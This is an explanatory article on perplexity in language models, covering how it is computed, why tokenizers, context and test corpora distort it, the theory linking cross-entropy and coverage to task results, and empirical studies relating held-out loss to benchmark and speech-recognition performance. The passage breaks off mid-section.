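# Perplexity as a predictor of language-model task performance and output quality

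## What perplexity measures and how it is computed

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its perplexity is low if it assigned high probabilities to the words that appear in the text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The lowest possible value is 1, which means that the model gave every word in the text a probability of 1. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute perplexity from a text alone, without test questions or human judges, which is much of its appeal as a substitute for more expensive tests.

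Perplexity comes from speech recognition. Fred Jelinek and his colleagues at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center worked on statistical speech recognisers from 1975. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) credits them with inventing the term "language model". In 1977 Bahl, Baker, Jelinek and Mercer presented perplexity to the Acoustical Society of America as a measure of how difficult a recognition task is. The task of recognising a spoken digit, with all ten digits equally likely, has a perplexity of 10, and free dictation has a much higher one.

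Researchers then used perplexity to rate models. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues wrote in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (1992) that in speech recognition, machine translation, spelling correction and similar tasks, models with lower cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) lead directly to better performance. Jurafsky and Martin write more cautiously in their chapter *N-gram Language Models* that better perplexity usually accompanies better task results but does not guarantee them. They advise confirming any gain on the real task. Later studies tested the link in speech recognition using word error rate, the share of words a recogniser gets wrong.

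### Tokens and next-token prediction

Modern models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that a program called a tokenizer cuts from the text. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) describes the usual way to build the tokenizer's vocabulary, which is to start with every single character, add the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, and repeat until the vocabulary has the intended size. Common words end up as one token, while rare words and many words from languages that are scarce in the sample stay in pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

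Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, "all" gets 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. To score existing text, the program feeds in the text and records the probability the model gave to the actual next token at each position.

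The chain rule of probability turns these separate numbers into the probability of the whole text, with the vertical bar standing for "given":

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The rule applies only to models that read from left to right. Perplexity is not well defined for models such as BERT, which fill in gaps using the words on both sides, according to *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide by Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library of language models.

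### From probabilities to perplexity

The probability of a text shrinks with every token, since each step multiplies it by a number below 1. A long text would look worse than a short one for no other reason than its length. The remedy is to average. Cross-entropy, which people in the field also call the loss, is the average negative log-probability per token:

Cross-entropy = −(1/n) × Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

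Perplexity is its exponential:

Perplexity = exp(cross-entropy) = P(w₁, …, wₙ)^(−1/n)

To compute perplexity, a program goes through the text token by token and adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the actual tokens. It then divides the total by the number of tokens, which gives the cross-entropy, and exponentiates the result. It uses logarithms partly because the product of many small probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to represent. The cross-entropy is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2. The perplexity is the same either way, provided the exponentiation uses the same base as the logarithm.

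In the second form of the formula, perplexity is a geometric mean of inverse probabilities, so one very improbable token can raise it a lot. A token with probability zero makes the perplexity infinite. Early models, which counted word sequences, needed corrections to avoid this. Neural models always give every token a nonzero probability.

*N-gram Language Models* illustrates the formula with a language of three words: red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue", but 6.60 on "blue blue blue blue red", which is worse than the first model and higher than the number of words in the language. Perplexity therefore depends on both the model and the text. The chapter also reports perplexities for real models trained on 38 million words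 of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. A model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, one that used the previous word had 170, and one that used the previous two words had 109.

### Why a perfect model has a perplexity above 1

Some of the uncertainty lies in the text and no model can remove it. The same chapter borrows a horse race to explain the idea. Eight horses have chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each. The entropy of the race, the average number of bits needed to report the winner with the best possible code, is

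H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) = 2 bits

A forecaster who knows these chances exactly still has a perplexity of 2² = 4. One who wrongly gives every horse a 1/8 chance has a cross-entropy of 3 bits, one bit higher because of the error, and a perplexity of 2³ = 8.

The split holds in general. Let p be the true distribution of the source and m the model's distribution. Then

H(p, m) = −Σ p(x) log m(x)

= −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log (p(x) / m(x))

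= H(p) + KL(p ‖ m)

The first term is the entropy of the source. The second is the KL divergence, the part of the cross-entropy that comes from the model's error. It is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. For running text, the same identity applies to whole sequences, with each term divided by the sequence length. Writers can continue in many ways after most words, so the entropy of their text is above zero, and even a perfect model has a perplexity above 1.

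Nobody knows the true distribution of English, so nobody can tell how much of a perplexity of 12 is due to the model's errors. But a model can be used to compute an upper bound on the entropy of English. Brown and colleagues trained a model on 583 million words and tested it on the Brown Corpus, about 6 million characters of American prose from 1961, which gave a bound of 1.75 bits per character. A code based on their model would compress the corpus to that size, compared with 4.43 bits per character for the standard Unix compression program of the time. They were confident that better models would lower the bound.

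All perplexity measurement estimates the cross-entropy for a source by averaging over one long sample. A theorem justifies this for sources whose statistics do not drift over time and whose long samples are representative. Natural language does not fully meet the first condition, so the estimate is approximate.

The decomposition helps compare two models even when both terms are unknown. If the models score the same text, the entropy term is the same for both and cancels, so the difference in their cross-entropies estimates the difference in their KL divergences. The entropy term does not cancel between different texts, so a model can have a lower perplexity on contract boilerplate than on poems and still be closer to the true distribution on the poems.

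### Scoring the prompt, the output or both

Users of language models mostly work with a prompt and an output, and perplexity depends on which tokens are included in the average. Suppose a prompt has four tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05. The output also has four tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8 given the prompt, and 0.02, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 without it.

| Span scored | Product of the probabilities | Tokens | Perplexity |
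|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output together | 0.000005 | 8 | 4.60 |
| Output given the prompt | 0.05 | 4 | 2.11 |
| Output without the prompt | 0.0002 | 4 | 8.41 |

The joint perplexity of 4.60 is a poor measure of the output because it is the geometric mean of the prompt's perplexity, 10, and the output's perplexity given the prompt, 2.11. If the prompt had 400 tokens with the same perplexity, the joint perplexity would be 9.85, and the quality of a four-token output would barely affect it. The output given the prompt is the natural span for measuring how probable an answer is as an answer to this question. The perplexity of the output without the prompt measures how common the wording is in general. Comparing the last two rows shows the effect of the prompt, which makes the output 250 times as probable (0.05 against 0.0002).

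Training uses these spans too. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token in enormous collections of text, and the cross-entropy includes every token. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example instructions with good responses. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the cross-entropy in SFT includes only the response tokens, each predicted given the instruction, as in the second row of the table.

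In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers, and training makes those with a high reward more probable. The reward may reflect people's preferences between answers or an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. RL does not aim to lower cross-entropy on a fixed text.

Researchers often report the results of such training as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being correct, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 65%.

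### Four uses of the same formula

The formula does not fix who wrote the text or which model scores it. Four combinations are common, and they answer different questions.

| Text | Scoring model | Name | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text the model did not train on | The model under test | Held-out loss | How well does the model predict writing of this kind? |
| A known correct answer, given the question | The model under test | Reference-answer loss | How much probability does the model give to this correct answer? |
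| An output the model produced itself | The same model | Output likelihood | How probable is this output by the model's own lights? |
| An output of one model | A second model | Generative perplexity | How predictable is the first model's text for the second? |

The split into entropy and KL divergence shows how perplexity on held-out human text differs from perplexity on the model's own output. For held-out text, the source is human writing, and the KL term measures the model's distance from it. When the model generates the text, it is also the source. If the program samples straight from the model's probabilities, p and m are the same distribution, so the KL term is zero, leaving on average only the model's own entropy. A low value then shows that the model concentrates its probability on few continuations, but not whether those continuations are true.

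Reference-answer loss measures how well a model predicts a single string marked as correct, rather than a distribution of human-written text. Any probability the model assigns to a different wording of the same answer does not reduce the loss.

The logarithm of generative perplexity is the generating model's entropy plus its divergence from the scoring model. A generator can therefore score well just by repeating itself, which is one of several limits of the measure. In *Promises, Outlooks and Challenges of Diffusion Language Modeling*, Deschenaux and Gulcehre (2024) used generative perplexity to compare GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that writes from left to right, with SEDD, a model that starts from masked or random tokens and refines the whole passage in steps. They used the large version of GPT-2 to score the texts of both. They could compute only an upper bound on SEDD's own perplexity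 on human text.

Held-out loss and reference-answer loss are used to compare models on the same text. Output likelihood is usually used to compare outputs from the same model, in order to select particular outputs or treat them as suspect. Evidence for one use does not carry over to the other. For example, even if models with lower held-out loss answer more questions correctly, the answers that a given model finds more probable may not be the correct ones.

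### What changes the number but not the model's ability

The most common mistake in comparing perplexities is to ignore differences between tokenizers. Suppose two models give the same text the same total probability, with a negative logarithm of 2,200 nats, but one tokenizer cuts the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. The first model has a cross-entropy of 2.2 nats per token and a perplexity of 9.0, and the second has a cross-entropy of 2.75 and a perplexity of 15.6, although they predict the text equally well. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* tested 19 models from five families on WikiText-2 and found that differences in tokenization can shift ordinary perplexity by up to 21.6%. In their chapter *Large Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin therefore advise using perplexity to compare models that share a tokenizer.

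The usual repair is to divide by something that belongs to the text. Bits per byte, which Gao and colleagues popularised in 2020 with a training corpus called the Pile, divides by the text's length in bytes, the units in which computers store it. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion from a cross-entropy in nats per token:

Bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × cross-entropy / ln 2

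Both models in the example come out at 0.79 bits per byte. Dividing by the number of words works similarly. If the text has 700 words, both models have a perplexity of 23.2 per word. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes an evaluation program, lm-eval, that reports bits per byte along with perplexity per word and per byte. *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) cautions that perplexity per word reduces the bias from tokenizers but doesn't eliminate it.

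Many papers call bits per byte independent of the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) collects such statements and lists as its first myth the claim that bits per byte is independent of vocabulary size and tokenization algorithm. Dividing by bytes makes the unit the same for every tokenizer, but the tokenizer can still affect the probability used in the formula.

Researchers have known for decades that a model can often produce the same string from several token sequences. Brown and colleagues gave the example of "bedrock", which their model could produce as one token or as two tokens with no space between them. The true probability of the string is the sum over all these sequences, but the usual calculation counts only one. Brown and colleagues accepted that this slightly overstated the cross-entropy, because one sequence had nearly all the probability in their model.

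*Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for how well models fit text, points out that the shortcut disadvantages models with more possible ways to divide a text into tokens if they give any probability to the uncounted divisions. It prefers training all the models with one vocabulary when researchers can still choose. For models that already exist, it falls back on bits per byte, which is a better basis for comparison than raw perplexity.

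Context length affects perplexity because a token is easier to predict with more text before it. GPT-2 can process up to 1,024 tokens at a time. If an evaluator splits a long document into separate blocks of that size, the first tokens in each block have almost no context. Hugging Face evaluated GPT-2 Large on WikiText-2 this way and got a perplexity of 19.44. Perplexity fell to 16.44 with overlapping windows, which gave each scored token at least 512 tokens of context wherever the document allowed.

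The choice of test corpus affects perplexity much more. In Deschenaux and Gulcehre's measurements, the smallest GPT-2 had a perplexity of 39.6 on WikiText-2, 52.8 on the One Billion Word corpus and 130.0 on the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated newspaper text. The choice of corpus can also change how models rank. The large GPT-2 had a lower perplexity than the smallest on WikiText-2, at 26.7, but a higher one on the Penn Treebank, at 139.4.

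Perplexity is falsely low on text that was in the training data. A model that has memorised a passage can approach a perplexity of 1 on it, and Serrano and colleagues recommend checking for leaked test text whenever the value is close to 1. Information about the test text can also leak in subtler ways. Brown and colleagues noted that their cross-entropy would have been noticeably lower if they had restricted the model to the characters that occur in the test sample. Testing many versions of a model on the same text and keeping the best also makes the figure falsely low, because the developers gradually tune the model to that text.

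Finally, evaluators can average before or after exponentiating. Suppose one document has 900 tokens and a cross-entropy of 2, and another has 100 tokens and a cross-entropy of 4. Pooling all the tokens, as Hugging Face's code does, gives an average cross-entropy of 2.2 and a perplexity of 9.0. Weighting the two documents equally gives an average cross-entropy of 3 and a perplexity of 20.1. Computing each document's perplexity first and then averaging gives 31.0, because exponentiating magnifies the effect of the document with the higher cross-entropy. A paper could call any of these three results "average perplexity", even though they all come from the same probabilities.

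## What low cross-entropy guarantees in theory

The argument that better predictors should do better at tasks is based on the KL divergence, the only part of the cross-entropy that training can lower. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) divides it into error from imperfect optimisation and error from the limits of the model family. If both go to zero, the model's answers follow the same distribution as the answers in the data, so they have the same average score on any task.

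Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, extends the argument to a KL divergence that is small but not zero. It uses the total variation distance TV(p, m), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the data distribution p and the model m give to any set of answers. With the KL divergence in nats,

TV(p, m) ≤ √(KL(p ‖ m) / 2)

If a task scores every answer between 0 and 1, the average scores of answers drawn from p and from m differ by at most TV(p, m). Therefore

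|average score under p − average score under m| ≤ √(KL(p ‖ m) / 2)

A KL divergence of 0.02 nats, for example, gives a bound of 0.1. If 70% of the answers in the data are correct, then between 60% and 80% of the model's sampled answers are correct.

Low cross-entropy guarantees output only as good as the data. If 70% of the answers on a forum are right, a perfect model of the forum is right 70% of the time, and it can't solve a problem that nobody on the forum can solve.

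A reduction in KL divergence can also lower the score, even though the bound holds. Suppose again that 70% of the answers in the data are correct. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 90% has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, and one that gives it 65% has only 0.006 nats. The second model predicts the data much better but is correct less often. A lower KL divergence forces the model's score closer to the data's score, which may be below the model's previous score.

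### Why the bound fails for long answers

The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the KL divergences of its tokens, so it usually grows with length. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token puts the model's perplexity only about 1% above the lowest possible value.

| Tokens in the answer | KL divergence of the answer (nats) | Bound on total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.71 |
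| 200 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.24 |

Total variation can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at 200 tokens or more. To guarantee a score within 0.1 of the data's score on 1,000-token answers, the KL divergence would have to be at most 0.00002 nats per token.

Very different models can have the same KL divergence, so a better inequality would not solve the problem. Suppose each question has a single 1,000-token answer in the data. One model gives each answer token a probability of 99%. Its KL divergence is about 10 nats per answer, and it reproduces a whole answer only once in about 23,000 attempts. Another model always reproduces the answers to 95% of the questions but has a KL divergence of 200 nats on each of the remaining 5%, so its average is also 10 nats.

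More careful training cannot always keep the KL divergence small when answers are long. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a family of models that have only one adjustable parameter. For any method of choosing a model from the family, there is a data distribution for which the KL divergence is at least H/(4n) with probability at least 25%, where H is the length of the answers and n is the number of training examples.

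### The coverage profile

Chen and colleagues wanted to explain why starting from a better next-token predictor does not ensure better results after reinforcement learning, as several earlier studies had found. Their proposal is to look at how often the model gives an answer far too little probability, instead of at the average error. They define the coverage profile as

Cov(N) = P[ p(y | x) / m(y | x) ≥ N ]

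where x is a question and y is an answer drawn from the data distribution. In words, Cov(N) is the share of the data's answers to which the model gives at most 1/N of the probability they have in the data. Despite the name, a small value is good.

The KL divergence is the mean of the logarithm of the ratio in the formula. The coverage profile describes the upper tail of that logarithm, so it distinguishes the two models above. Cov(1,000) is 1 for the model that is slightly unsure of every token and 0.05 for the model that fails on 5% of the questions.

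The coverage profile matters most for best-of-N sampling, in which a program draws N answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, the expected score of best-of-N is pass@N. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is sufficient for this method to work. If Cov(M) is at most 1/2, 2M ln(1/ε) samples are enough to bring the expected score within Cov(M) + ε of the average score of the answers in the data. For M = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 922 samples.

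Good coverage is also necessary, but only in the worst case. For any model and any N, there is a task on which best-of-N scores below the data's answers by at least half of Cov(2N). Chen and colleagues construct this task by rewarding only answers whose probability under the model is at most 1/(2N) of their probability in the data. N draws from the model are then at most half as likely to include a rewarded answer as one draw from the data. A model with poor coverage may still do well on a task that rewards other answers.

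These guarantees still require the data to contain good answers. If an answer drawn from the data has a 10% chance of being correct, the possible shortfall is ten times as large, and the model must meet a stricter standard. For example, if Cov(N/10) is 0.02, the error is at most 0.2 with on the order of N samples.

A low KL divergence does ensure good coverage. For N of at least e (about 2.72),

Cov(N) ≤ KL(p ‖ m) / ln(N/e)

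With a KL divergence of 1 nat and N = 1,000, the bound is 1/5.9, or 0.17. The model therefore gives at most 17% of the data's answers a probability that is too low by a factor of 1,000 or more. Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.71 for the same KL divergence, but it limits the error of a single sample, while the coverage bound allows for many samples.

But the coverage bound has the same problem with length. At a KL divergence of 10 nats the bound is 1.7, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. It also implies that an error of ε requires roughly exp(KL/ε) samples, a number that would grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Chen and colleagues show that the bound is close to the best possible for an arbitrary pair of distributions. To get a better guarantee, they had to use the fact that the model was trained on the data.

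### Why coverage can be good when KL divergence is large

A rare answer can make the KL divergence infinite while Cov(N) stays small. Suppose one answer in a thousand in the data is of an unusual kind, and a model estimates its frequency by counting examples. With 500 training examples, there is a 61% chance that none contains the unusual answer, in which case the model gives it a probability of zero and the KL divergence is infinite. Cov(N) is still only 0.001 for any N of 2 or more, because the model underestimates the probability of just 0.1% of the data's answers. With many thousands of examples, the estimated frequency would almost certainly be within a factor of two of the truth.

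Chen and colleagues prove a general version for maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model in a given family with the lowest cross-entropy on the training data. For N of at least 8, with a probability of at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

Cov(N) ≤ F / ln N + C

F = min over ε of [ ln 𝒩(ε) / n + ε ]

C = [ ln 𝒩(c ln N) + ln(1/δ) ] / n

Here n is the number of training examples and c is a constant. 𝒩(α) measures how rich the model family is by counting the reference models needed so that every model in the family is within α of one of them in the log-probability of every answer. F is the usual statistical error in learning a distribution precisely. It is divided by ln N, so raising N from 10 to 1,000 cuts this term to a third. C uses a much coarser measure of richness and accounts for rare answers that the training examples may have missed.

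The proof compares each candidate model with the true distribution on the training data:

1. If a model has poor coverage, many training examples are answers to which it gives about N times too little probability.
2. Each such example lowers the model's log-likelihood by about ln N relative to the true distribution.
3. The model can make up for this by giving the other examples more probability than the true distribution does. But on a random sample it can gain only about nF in total this way.
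4. A model with poor enough coverage therefore has a lower likelihood than the true distribution. Maximum likelihood cannot select it if the true distribution is itself in the family.

The argument works as long as each badly covered answer adds at least about ln N to the KL divergence, but the actual amount can be far higher and can grow with the length of the answer. This is why Chen and colleagues say that coverage generalizes faster than cross-entropy, meaning that it becomes good with fewer training examples.

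Length can still matter indirectly, since 𝒩 may grow with the length of the answers in a very flexible family of models. For one such family, Chen and colleagues replace length with a measure of how much the tokens vary given the text before them, which is smaller if most tokens are nearly predictable. Real training also only approximates maximum likelihood. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear model, plain stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model a little after each example, can leave coverage poor unless the number of examples grows with the length of the answers. Rescaling each adjustment by its size removes the problem. They think Adam, a common training algorithm that does something similar, may have the same benefit, but they have not proved it.

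### Experiments on finding paths in graphs

To test the theory, Chen and colleagues trained small models similar to GPT-2 to write out a path through a graph. Because they had designed the data distribution, they could compute both the KL divergence and the coverage profile.

In the first experiment, every graph had four valid paths, and the data always used one of them. A rule based on odd and even node numbers picked the path for 90% of the graphs, and the opposite rule picked it for the other 10%. Each graph contained enough information to work out which rule applied, but this was too hard for the model to learn during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model had trained on both rules equally often, along with graphs whose paths were random.

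KL divergence fell throughout the 50,000 steps of fine-tuning. Coverage improved until the model handled both kinds of graph about equally well, then got worse as the model came to favour the common rule. To see why in an idealised case, suppose a model knows the two candidate paths but not which rule applies, so the probabilities it gives them don't vary between graphs.

| Probability of the common rule's path / the rare rule's path | KL divergence (nats) | Cov(4) | pass@1 | pass@8 |
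|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% / 10% | 0.33 | 0.10 | 82% | 95.7% |

The second row has better cross-entropy and single-answer accuracy than the first, but eight attempts are less likely to include the right path. In the conference version of the paper, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in training) by their success with 4, 8 and 12 samples. KL divergence and coverage predicted success about equally well with few samples, but coverage predicted it better with many.

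The second experiment lengthened the paths by increasing the number of intermediate layers in the graph from 8 to 16 and then 24. In 94% of the graphs, only one path was valid, and the model learned these quickly. Another 5% followed a rule that the model could not learn from the examples it had, and in the last 1% the path was picked at random from 16. By the end of training, KL divergence was proportional to path length, while Cov(16) was about the same for all three lengths.

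Chen and colleagues built both tasks to bring out these effects. The experiments show that cross-entropy and coverage can diverge in a trained neural network, but not how often this happens in large models trained on ordinary text.

### Choosing a checkpoint without knowing the data distribution

The coverage profile depends on p(y | x), which is unknown for real text, so nobody can compute it directly. Developers usually keep the checkpoint with the lowest cross-entropy, but Chen and colleagues propose a tournament instead. It compares each checkpoint with every other one by measuring the share of held-out examples to which the other checkpoint gives at least N times as much probability. A checkpoint's score is the largest of these shares, and the tournament selects the checkpoint with the lowest score.

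Suppose checkpoint B gives 95% of the held-out answers 1.65 times as much probability as checkpoint A, and gives the other 5% one-hundredth as much. B has the lower cross-entropy, by about 0.24 nats per answer. But A wins a tournament with N = 10, because A scores 0, B scores 0.05, and the lower score wins.

The tournament comes with a guarantee. If there are K checkpoints and a is between 0 and 1, the winner satisfies, up to a constant factor,

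Cov(N^(1+a)) ≤ best Cov(N^a) + 1/N^(1−a) + ln(K/δ)/n

With N = 100 and a = 1/2, the winner's Cov(1,000) is at most the best Cov(10) among the candidates, plus 0.1 and a term that shrinks as the number of held-out examples grows. In the graph experiment, the tournament picked checkpoints with a higher pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence. The tournament needs only the probabilities that each checkpoint gives to held-out answers, so trying it on large models would take little compute.

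The tournament also avoids the main theorem's strongest assumption, that the model family contains the true data distribution. No real model family is likely to contain the exact distribution of human text. Without this assumption, maximum likelihood can choose a model with worse coverage however much data there is. Chen and colleagues give an example with two candidates, one of which is close to the true probabilities everywhere. Maximum likelihood picks the other at least a quarter of the time.

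The guarantees also assume that the training questions and the later task's questions come from the same distribution, and that the data include good answers to them. For reasoning tasks, the coverage profile may be too strict because it depends on the probability of the entire written solution. A model can assign low probability to the derivation in the data and still reach the right final answer through a different one.

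### Coverage and later training

Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, used the idea to modify supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Ordinary SFT keeps raising the probability of every example answer, including those the model can already produce easily, and this can take probability away from other useful answers. TailSFT skips the examples in each batch whose loss has fallen the most since fine-tuning began. In a graph task like the one above, ordinary SFT had the lowest cross-entropy and the highest pass@1, but TailSFT and two simpler ways of skipping examples had a much higher pass@8.

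Malladi and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B, an open language model, on mathematics and code. They used pass@16 as a stand-in for the coverage profile. TailSFT raised pass@16 in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and benchmark, by up to 16.8 percentage points, while the changes in pass@1 were mixed. They continued with reinforcement learning in five cases. The TailSFT models' final pass@1 was 1.2 to 3.9 points higher in all five, including the three coding cases where it had started lower.

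These gains fit a common view of RL, described in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), that it mostly increases the frequency of successful behaviour that the base model (the model before RL) can already produce. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports direct tests of this view in which only a fully correct output earned a reward. On one competition mathematics problem, a model first fine-tuned on the correct derivation soon reached about 85% correct answers, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%. In another test, models had to produce a specific quotation, and those that gave it almost no probability at the start never learned it. Both tests are narrow, but they isolate the effect of the starting probability.

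In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) show a similar result for a simplified linear model with one correct answer per question. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, RL needs a number of attempts roughly proportional to 1/α to make that answer reliable. When α is hardly better than random guessing, this number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. But if a checker can verify each token as the model writes it, the number need not grow exponentially, so RL can succeed even when the base model has almost no chance of producing the full answer.

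Good coverage at the start does not guarantee that RL will be efficient either, because the model that produces the samples changes during RL, whereas best-of-N always samples from the base model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a case in which the base model needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best answer. REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm, at first drives the probability of that answer close to zero, even as the average reward rises. It can then take exponentially many steps to recover. The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the base model, does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow the necessary improvement also allows the collapse. Huang and colleagues prove that several algorithms avoid the problem if the penalty is repeatedly reset to measure movement away from the most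 recent version of the model.

Post-training can also reduce coverage in practice. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) finds that, for the largest models tested, the base model often solves more tasks than its post-trained version when given many attempts. The smallest models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, gained coverage from post-training, mainly because it taught them basic skills such as writing well-formed requests to external tools.

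## Held-out loss and benchmark scores

Theory alone does not establish how closely task results follow held-out loss in practice, so researchers have measured it. They usually record several models' losses on the same held-out text and their scores on a task, then look for a curve that fits the points.

### Speech recognition and the Meena chatbot

A classical speech recogniser gives each possible transcript two scores, one for how well the words match the sound and one from a language model for how probable the words are. A better language model should therefore mean fewer wrong words. Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld reported evidence for this in *Evaluation Metrics for Language Models* (1998). Klakow and Peters (2002) found that the relation is close to a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales:

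ln(word error rate) = α × ln(perplexity) + β

The slope α determines how much lowering the perplexity reduces errors. Halving the perplexity removes about 19% of the errors if α is 0.3, but about 3% if α is 0.05.

In *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with modern recognisers and found that the slope varies. On the harder recordings in LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks, it was about 0.27 for perplexities below 50 and 0.09 above. On spontaneous Spanish speech it was below 0.05 throughout. A modern recogniser already learns some language modelling from the transcripts it trains on, so a separate language model adds less unless it was trained on much more text. The English language models had about 80 times as much text as the transcripts, and the Spanish ones about 6 times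 as much. The benefit also depends on how much audio the recogniser can use at once. Adding a language model cut the English recogniser's error rate from 40.8% to 18.1% when it could use only 0.3 seconds of sound at a time, and from 5.0% to 3.9% when it could use the full recording.

Perplexity can also change with almost no effect on errors. Zeineldeen and colleagues varied a language model's temperature, which sharpens or flattens its probabilities without changing the ranking of the possible next tokens. Perplexity ranged from 34 to 135, but the error rate stayed between 3.71% and 3.87% after they readjusted the language model's weight in the recogniser. In another test, they changed which token marked the end of a sentence for Qwen2-0.5B, a small general-purpose language model. Its perplexity per word fell from 356 to 167, and the error rate remained 4.42%.

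*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) provided some of the best-known evidence that perplexity tracks the quality of a model's own writing. The researchers trained many versions of Google's chatbot Meena on the same 40 billion words of social media conversations, varying the architecture, the size and the length of training. Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, and a version's score was the average of the two percentages. The specificity question was meant to catch evasive replies. A trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time but was never specific.

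Perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the score when workers chatted freely with the versions, and for 94% on a fixed set of 1,477 conversations. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and scored 72%, while people scored 86%. Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that lowering perplexity further might be enough to match the human score, though they did not know whether the trend would continue.

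The conditions favoured a close fit because all the versions had the same training data, test text and procedure for choosing replies. Changing that procedure and adding a filter raised the score to 79%. Perplexity can't account for this gain because it measures only the model's predictions, not how a program picks replies from them.

### Fitting benchmark scores to loss

Developers would like to know how a large model will score before they pay to train it. The usual forecast has two steps. The first uses a scaling law, a formula fitted to small models that predicts the held-out loss L from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

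L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants (this α is unrelated to the slope above).

The second step converts the predicted loss into a benchmark score. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, used an exponential curve for this. In the notation of Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, it is

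score = a × exp(c × L) + b

with a, b and c fitted to the small models. The same form works for the error rate, which is 1 minus the accuracy. Since perplexity is exp(L), the formula makes the score a straight-line function of perplexity raised to the power c.

Suppose a benchmark has four options per question, so that guessing scores 25%, and the fit gives a = 5, b = 0.25 and c = −1. The predicted accuracy is 28% at a loss of 5, 34% at 4, 50% at 3 and 93% at 2. Reducing the loss from 5 to 4 therefore raises accuracy by 6 points, while reducing it from 3 to 2 raises accuracy by 43. Below a loss of about 1.9 the formula gives an accuracy above 100%, so it can hold only over a limited range.

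Two other papers from 2024 supported the use of loss in this role. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du, Zeng and colleagues, found that models with the same loss tend to score alike even if they differ in size or amount of training data. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, reported a roughly linear relation between loss and benchmark scores, using "compression" to mean low cross-entropy. Earlier attempts to predict scores directly from parameters, data or computing power gave noisier results.

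### Which training choices move the curve

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to investigate what determines the relation between held-out loss and benchmark results. For each way of training a model, they collected 200 to 800 checkpoints and fitted a curve to them. They then changed one part of the training, retrained from scratch and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve.

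Their nine benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, but the measure was reference-answer loss, not accuracy. The curve that fitted best was a shifted power law:

benchmark loss = K × (L − E₁)^κ + E₂

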